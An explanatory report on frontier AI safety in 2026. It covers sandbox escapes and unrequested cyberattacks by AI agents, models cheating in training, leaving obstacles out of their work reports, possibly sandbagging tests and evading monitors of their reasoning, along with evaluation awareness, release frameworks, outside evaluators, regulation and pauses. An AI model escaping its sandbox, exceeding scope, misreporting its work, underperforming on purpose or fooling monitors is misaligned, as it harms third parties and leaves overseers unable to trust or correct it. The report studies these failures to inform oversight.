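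Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now also check before each test that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved. They must tell the model which systems it may attack, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. In Anthropic's incidents, the model had been given a false claim about its environment, and the conflict with what it could see may have made real systems look like part of the exercise.

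Both companies are also changing how they train models. OpenAI now rewards agents for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping, and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April to repair them, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as cheating or faulty set-ups. To see what such tasks could do, it trained a model on 80 of them that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and several public Claude models. This supports the idea that repairing training tasks helps, although Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

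### Has anyone checked the changes?

Outsiders have examined parts of the events but verified few of the repairs. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned repairs.

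METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, so their findings provide little evidence of how well the later reforms work. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the public summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

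Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation of its incidents by METR, with an option to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. In October the company announced that METR researchers would have the same level of access as employees. Abdullahi (2026) says in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that this raises questions about independence and transparency. The Indian Express notes that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents.

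Security specialists disagreed about how much this access would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomes it too, but argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic could answer Krell's objection by admitting more people.

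Outside testers also need good security, because some of them use models without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried and failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. An initial scan of METR's tests found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

### Ordinary security errors, or a barrier that weakens?

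Ordinary errors contributed to most of these cases, and known methods can fix them. Testers can close an internet connection, check that a task is solvable and watch a test while it runs. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout compares the failures to the familiar mistake of blocking one route with a firewall and overlooking another. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

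This explanation fits the Hugging Face case less well. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. More capable models should be better at finding such flaws, and developers run them so many times that even rare successes matter. If one run in 10,000 leads to an escape, 20,000 independent runs have an 86% chance of producing at least one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and their runs weren't independent, because an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

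Better behaviour could offset greater ability. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. AISI's simulations of OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern, with Astra completing far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since published Siren, which tests whether agents will or can escape from 26 sandboxes and what makes escape more likely. Results for several generations of models would be much more informative than a handful of incidents.

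Adding layers helps less if the same ability defeats several of them. Suppose a system has three layers and each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million runs, but if a single skill defeats all three, they could fail together once in 100. Anthropic has seen two safeguards fail for the same reason. Mythos 5 concluded that the internet was simulated, and when Anthropic later gave the model's reasoning to a monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour, the monitor accepted it and raised no alarm. Anthropic's live monitors, however, caught the behaviour reliably.

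I think the evidence supports both explanations. Basic precautions would probably have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, but a developer can't assume that a sandbox that held one model will hold the next. Anthropic's answer is to have each new model try to escape under close supervision, offline and ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real tests begin. This can reveal flaws that only the new model can find. But the developer has to rely on an outer sandbox that it has tested only with weaker models.

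## What must a system pass before release?

While a developer keeps a new model isolated, it has to decide who else may use it and when. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all go through roughly these steps, though the steps overlap and a bad result can send a model back for more training:

1. Staff measure what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, concentrating on abilities that could cause great harm.
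2. They compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability that oblige the company to add stated safeguards.
3. Engineers build those safeguards and try to defeat them.
4. Researchers look for misalignment, such as a tendency to exceed instructions or misreport work.
5. Outside organisations run tests of their own.
6. A named person or committee decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
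7. The company releases the model to a few customers, watches what happens, and then admits more.

The company publishes many of the results in a "system card", a long report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers everyday faults, such as invented facts, and tests of whether Astra respects warnings, takes bait during difficult hacking problems, or deceives users when its search tool is broken.

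### Rules that need no forecast

A rule that any model with a certain ability must have certain safeguards works whenever that ability arrives, because it ties the safeguards to the ability rather than to a date. By contrast, if a company had decided in 2023 to have its strictest safeguards ready by 2030, the plan would fail if dangerous abilities arrived in 2026 and would waste years of effort if they arrived in 2050.

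OpenAI's ratings of its models rose within months in 2026. On 9 July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, and none High in AI self-improvement. Eight weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached Critical in cybersecurity. By 17 November it also had a model rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI had published its rules in December 2023, when, as it later noted, no model was close to these levels.

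Such rules still depend on tests that detect an ability before it does harm, and on engineers having time to build the safeguards. If a model jumps from well below a threshold to well above it during training, the company may learn only afterward that the training needed stronger precautions. To reduce this risk, a company can take precautions when it only suspects they are needed, as OpenAI did with Astra. It can also use early-warning tests set below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does.

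### Three frameworks compared

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

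Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now relies on regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety work, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". The company must review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

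| Company and version | Thresholds | Who decides | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical, in each of three kinds of ability | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No longer promises to pause in every case where its safeguards fall short |
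| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Levels for misuse, for AI research and, more tentatively, for misalignment | Internal governance bodies | No fixed list of safeguards, so the safety case only has to satisfy the reviewers |

To use its exception, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the risks, announce that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would make that judgement itself. At all three companies, people whose employer gains from a release make the final decision, and no outsider can veto it.

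Companies can also change which abilities they track. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered harmful persuasion, but the company dropped it from its tracked categories in 2025, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses only the other three. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still lists persuasion among the areas the framework covers.

### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

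On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. As OpenAI explains, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them.
- Given only a general aim, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

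A single score can't determine the answer, because "many" is a matter of judgement and no laboratory can test a model on every critical system. OpenAI instead combined several kinds of evidence. With its normal safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. A perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability, because the model might also solve problems harder than any in the test.

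A public test's problems may also have appeared in a model's training data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore wrote a second test using serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra's knowledge ends in April, so it could not have memorised them. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run code outside the browser's sandbox.

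On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following days. OpenAI meant to keep the restrictions on Astra's hacking skills for longer. The public version helps with defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack. OpenAI planned to give less restricted access first to selected testers, and then to the vetted members of a programme called Daybreak Blue.

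Anthropic and Google also restrict their most capable cyber versions to vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to, and it told the government who they were.

A stage that lasts only a few days will catch faults that appear often, but probably not those that only a rare task or a patient attacker would expose. The restrictions on cyber work also have to hold against users who lie about what they want, so OpenAI tests jailbreaks as well as straightforward requests.

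### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back for its conduct

OpenAI shelved Astra's first update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The lighter GPT-6.1 Sol still went on sale.

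The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover abilities and don't set a pass mark for staying within scope. OpenAI had to decide how much disobedience was too much, and it decided against the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence that an assessment of misalignment can stop a release, not just add a warning to the system card. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would make the same decision again.

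OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than the shelved model, though it may be much better.

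Suppose an agent finishes nine parts of a job, can't open a file needed for the tenth, and reports that the job is done. The user may then rely on work that doesn't exist, even though no one has lost data or control of a computer. OpenAI says it is investigating why this happens.

### What the November card says about self-improvement

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 framework, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means either fully automated AI research or progress sustained for months at about five times the 2024 pace.

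According to thezvi, OpenAI used five tests. At the first stage, the model had to find out why real research experiments had failed and write programs that sped up a calculation on an OpenAI chip. At the second stage, it had to train a small language model faster, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and build models from competition data. GPT-6.2 Astra made its largest gain on the small-model training test. thezvi thinks the tests are too few for a full assessment but good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff have learned from using the model.

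These tasks are also well specified, so they are weak evidence of whether a system can choose a research direction. But the High rating doesn't depend on that skill, because an assistant can speed up research without it.

This threshold matters as soon as OpenAI's own researchers start using a model. OpenAI considers two main dangers. The first is that a model could corrupt the research that later decisions depend on, for instance by changing test results, producing bad training data or giving a misleading account of an experiment. Corrupted research may look like ordinary work and do no harm until a later model inherits the fault. The second is that a model could take passwords or copies of model weights and run without permission.

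The omitted obstacles are more serious in this setting because a researcher who hears that an experiment worked, but not that half the data failed to load, may build the next safeguard on a false result. Before expanding internal use of the model for programming, OpenAI tested its behaviour, strengthened the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, which monitors models' tasks from one place and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

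The new models also made the cyber restrictions harder to maintain. On OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, which is also rated Critical, succeeded in 50.5% of attempts at a quarter of the price. Early tests found both new models easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests, which left them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

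### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its runs. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

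Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true failure rate may be far lower than this 95% upper bound, but the tests can't show that it is. The table applies the bound to a model that people use a million times a day.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.0056% | 56 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

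A system that fails 1,000 times a day might be tolerable if the failures are badly formatted spreadsheets, but not if they are attacks on other people's computers. To test for the rarest and worst failures, a developer would need millions of runs without a failure, and each run of a long task can take hours and cost a lot of money.

The runs must also be independent. If a developer runs each of 30 tasks 100 times, it has 3,000 runs but only 30 situations. If the model's behavior depends mostly on the situation, the effective *n* is closer to 30, and the bound is 10% instead of 0.1%.

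OpenAI's largest published simulation of Astra's ordinary work used more than 54,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's behaviour set off about half as many higher-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The sample is large enough that the difference between the models is probably real, and the tasks were closer to real use than invented puzzles would be. But Astra still set off some warnings, and a company's own programmers are unlikely to ask for the things a criminal would.

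The bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. Astra passed every run of OpenAI's own test of scope, and no number of extra runs of that test would have revealed the unrequested attacks that AISI saw in its simulations. OpenAI cautions in Astra's card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better in the tests. Calculations based on test results may therefore underestimate how often the model will misbehave after release, even if the test tasks look exactly like ordinary work to the people who wrote them.

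In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, published an experiment on "covert actions", such as hiding information that a user needs. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against such behaviour. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But after training, the models remarked more often that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the reasoning identified a test and more common if it didn't. Awareness of being tested may therefore explain part of the roughly thirtyfold improvement.

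The figures for newer models are less certain. *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* (Park, 2026) gives 41.1% as Apollo's measure of Astra's evaluation awareness. The byline describes Park as a "mind", which suggests an AI writer, so this number deserves more caution than the 2025 results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which is better evidence that awareness is increasing.

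A simple model shows how much damage awareness can do. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise fails as often as it would in real use. Only the unrecognised tests provide any information, so the upper bound becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − *a*))

After 3,000 clean runs, a model that recognised 41.1% of its tests could fail in up to 0.17% of real uses instead of 0.1%. If it recognised 90%, the bound would be 1%, or 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. If it recognised every test, the clean record would be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. These figures are pessimistic, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

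A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers after reasoning that they were part of a simulation. A model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real can be dangerous if it often mistakes real situations for simulations.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its staff's programming tasks. They can also alter the model itself, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a scenario as artificial. The model then misbehaved more in some tests. The increase gives a rough idea of how much the model's good conduct depends on recognising a test, though interfering with its activations can also change its behaviour in other ways.

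A model that recognizes a test of its ability may also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it could. In biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while outside testers at Sequitur Research found large improvements and those at SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed the tests and held back. But the testers also asked different questions, which could produce the same disagreement without any sandbagging. Whether the model sandbagged matters because a threshold gives no protection if a model can stay below it on purpose.

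### Reasoning that is harder to read

If a model behaves well in a test, its written reasoning may show whether it did so to follow its instructions or because it suspected that someone was watching. Monitors also read this reasoning while models work. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra solves problems in fewer written steps and has more control over what it writes down.

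A monitor can only read what a model writes, so if the model starts planning an action in one sentence instead of ten, the monitor has fewer chances to notice something wrong, whatever the reason for the change. Shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hiding something. An experienced mathematician also writes less than a student, because more of the work has become automatic.

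A model's control over its written reasoning is more worrying. OpenAI tests this directly by giving models a reason to evade a monitor, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading it than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose most of its value soon where it matters most. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

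This also makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. Researchers often count how many times a model writes that it may be in a test. If a later model writes this less often, it may have become less aware, or it may simply write less. GPT-6.2 Astra's increase is informative because it occurred despite the trend towards less revealing text.

### From test results to a safety case

A developer can list hundreds of results in a system card without explaining how they justify a release. In a safety case, the developer starts with the claim it wants to defend, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

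For Astra, the main claim might be that its public release won't lead to a severe cyberattack. There are three obvious ways to support it, and they depend on very different evidence:

- **The model can't do it.** OpenAI's Critical rating rules this argument out. It may still work for a weaker model, provided that testers gave the model good tools and it didn't sandbag.
- **The safeguards would stop it.** The evidence here includes attempts to jailbreak the model, the error rates of monitors and the vetting of people with wider access.
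- **The model wouldn't attempt it unasked.** OpenAI could cite Astra's perfect score for staying within scope, but would then have to explain AISI's contrary result.

A convincing case needs both the last argument, which covers an agent that attacks on its own initiative, and evidence of good refusals, which cover a criminal who asks for help. Writing the two arguments down separately makes gaps easier to see and lets the developer list in advance the findings that would defeat the case, such as a jailbreak that works reliably or a monitor that misses most attacks.

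The main weakness of a safety case is that whoever writes it usually wants the system released. A team that has already chosen a launch date can leave out evidence that weakens its argument. Google DeepMind's internal review offers some protection, but outside reviewers would be freer to reject the case, especially if they could run their own tests.

### What outside evaluators add

AISI and Apollo Research both tested Astra before its release. AISI's result on unrequested attacks shows why outside testing is useful, because AISI tried situations that OpenAI's own tests had not covered. Outside testers can also disagree. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cyber ability, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. Irregular did find that the new model could exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, but all 15 of its hardest challenges remained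 unsolved, so its test may have too few tasks at the level where the two models differ.

Traditional outside testing is limited because the developer chooses which version to share, when to share it and for how long. The developer may share an early version and then keep training it, or give testers so little time that they miss abilities that take weeks to bring out. Testers who see only the finished model also can't know how many failed versions came before it.

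In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working within a company for long periods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. METR's staff at Anthropic now have the same level of access as employees. Thezvi writes that OpenAI has announced "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, so its terms may be narrower than Anthropic's.

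Embedded evaluators could examine models that the public never uses, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. They could also see tests that a company ran but left out of its system card, and talk to staff who objected to a release. Their independence depends partly on who pays them, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and what happens if they recommend delay. If they can't publish without approval, they may still improve the company's decision, but outsiders have little more reason to trust it.

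### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring a test before release, though developers don't need a regulator's permission to release a model. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and to reduce the serious risks they find. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply and, in many cases, calls for independent outside evaluators.

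California relies more on disclosure. Since January 2026 its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can report that none did, because the law doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

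California's law makes a company's voluntary framework partly enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That strengthens specific promises, such as testing every model for certain abilities. But it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them, because a regulator can more easily prove that a developer skipped a promised test than that it misjudged whether its safeguards were "sufficient".

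## How long can a developer hold a system back?

The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 ranged from 11 days to at least six weeks. A rich company could wait longer, but every month of delay costs it money and gives competitors time to catch up. Once somebody else publishes an equivalent model, waiting protects the public much less.

### What waiting costs

Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026. If a new model would raise that by 10%, delaying it six weeks would cost about $750 million in sales, and more if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy. Its value reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day on the stock market, and fell to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

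A developer that stops using a new model also loses its help with research. Older models can still write code and run experiments, so the developer loses only the new model's advantage over the last one, but that loss grows as AI does more of the research.

Precautions slow research even when nothing is on hold. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, six months of that work would take just over seven months. OpenAI also acknowledges that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays".

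While a developer holds a model back, users go without whatever good it would have done them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, some people will die because of a delay, though nobody will be able to identify them.

### Held back from the public, at work inside the company

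A developer may use a model to write code while holding it back from the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, after research in sandboxes and before release to customers, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. Far fewer people use the model at this stage, but it may have much deeper access than a customer's agent would, and might, for example, edit the software that trains its successor.

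Pausing releases leaves a gap in a system's isolation unless the company also restricts internal use. OpenAI narrowed this gap in August by monitoring all of Astra's tool use.

Anthropic has added a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research on future models. Safety work is exempt, which is sensible because researchers can't learn how a model behaves without running it. But good isolation still matters during the wait, because the model is in use.

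### A six-month wait

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. If a developer finished the world's best model on 1 January and held it until 1 July, then by that estimate somebody else would publish an equally capable open model around 1 May, two months before the developer's release. Users could remove the open model's safeguards, and its publisher could not recall the copies they had downloaded.

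The example assumes that competitors keep working at their usual pace and that the four months start when the developer finishes its model. The second assumption may be too pessimistic. If the estimate compares public releases, competitors may catch up partly by studying a released model or training on its answers, which they can't do before its release. The lag for a particular dangerous ability could also be longer or shorter than the overall lag. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With a lag of nine months, the developer would still release first.

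Until May, the wait keeps criminals from using a model this capable, and the developer can use the model to find flaws in widely used software and get them fixed. After that, criminals can use the competitor's open model, so the last two months of waiting do little to prevent misuse. The extra time can still prevent accidents. If the developer's agents tend to exceed their instructions, the competitor's release doesn't correct this, and giving the agents to millions of customers would add to the harm.

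A developer acting alone can therefore delay misuse for about as long as its lead lasts, and it can keep its own model from causing accidents for as long as it can afford to hold the model back.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, so it decided on later delays case by case. The table lists the main pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
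|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks | Changes to training tasks | About a month | Repairs to the tasks |
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Attack tests and repairs |
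| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned restart in January |
| Anthropic, November | Weaknesses in detecting misuse | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Still in force at the end of November |

The two-week figure for August covers only part of what OpenAI stopped. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. Smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

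Less than a month later, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, so the summer's repairs had not been enough. OpenAI's next pause was shorter but also covered internal use. During it, the company had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI found no way for agents to escape easily without being detected by its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

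The pause also benefited others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests exposed a flaw in a data compression tool used by popular web software, and that the tool's developers have since released a fix. Eleven days was long enough to find serious flaws, but not to show that none remained.

Anthropic is using its six weeks mainly to better protect its weights and improve its next model's alignment. It has moved more than 100 employees from its core capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

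Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks, so a competitor that keeps going gains a noticeable lead. But in September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is between a ninth and a seventeenth of that time, which is why he wants governments and other companies to take part.

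### Proposals for waiting together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who could check that it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support. He also links to "Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter on the same theme.

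He gave two reasons for slowing down now. One was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within six to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over computers across the internet. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so extra time is more useful.

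In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. Independent testers could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and the law would require embedded evaluators. Regulators could also stop the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability if the safeguards didn't match those levels. The remaining principle would lengthen Anthropic's 14-day rule, so that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor.

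Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the simple model of self-improvement shows why. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and the first takes 12 months. The first ten doublings take about 52 months, and the next ten take about five. If every doubling also requires a new model and a 90-day wait, each set of ten takes 30 months longer, or about 82 months for the first set and 35 for the second. The wait therefore lengthens the slow early period by just over half, but makes the fast later period about seven times as long. A 14-day wait would only about double the later period. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

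Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who questioned response rates in the AI Impacts survey, wants to go further. Zvi reports that in November 2026 Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal response is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, worries that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected that people use such phrases for anything from extinction to a gradual loss of influence, outcomes that could justify very different sacrifices.

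Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely nor how he would find out in time if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei says yes, he and Christiano disagree mostly about whether such an agreement is possible; otherwise, they disagree about the danger itself.

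### OpenAI's proposed measure

Companies that agree to slow down need a way to tell when one of them has gone too far. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, the loss that scaling laws predict, is the average, over many tokens, of −log(the probability given to the token that actually came next), so a perfect predictor scores zero.

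GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a 37% chance, and 0.69 means 50%.

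Pachocki suggests that companies agree not to exceed a certain score, and perhaps limits on other measurements, until they can monitor AI better. His example of a sufficient improvement is a successor to monitors that read written reasoning. Such a limit would take effect whenever models reached it, however much of the research AI had done. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it would be much better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

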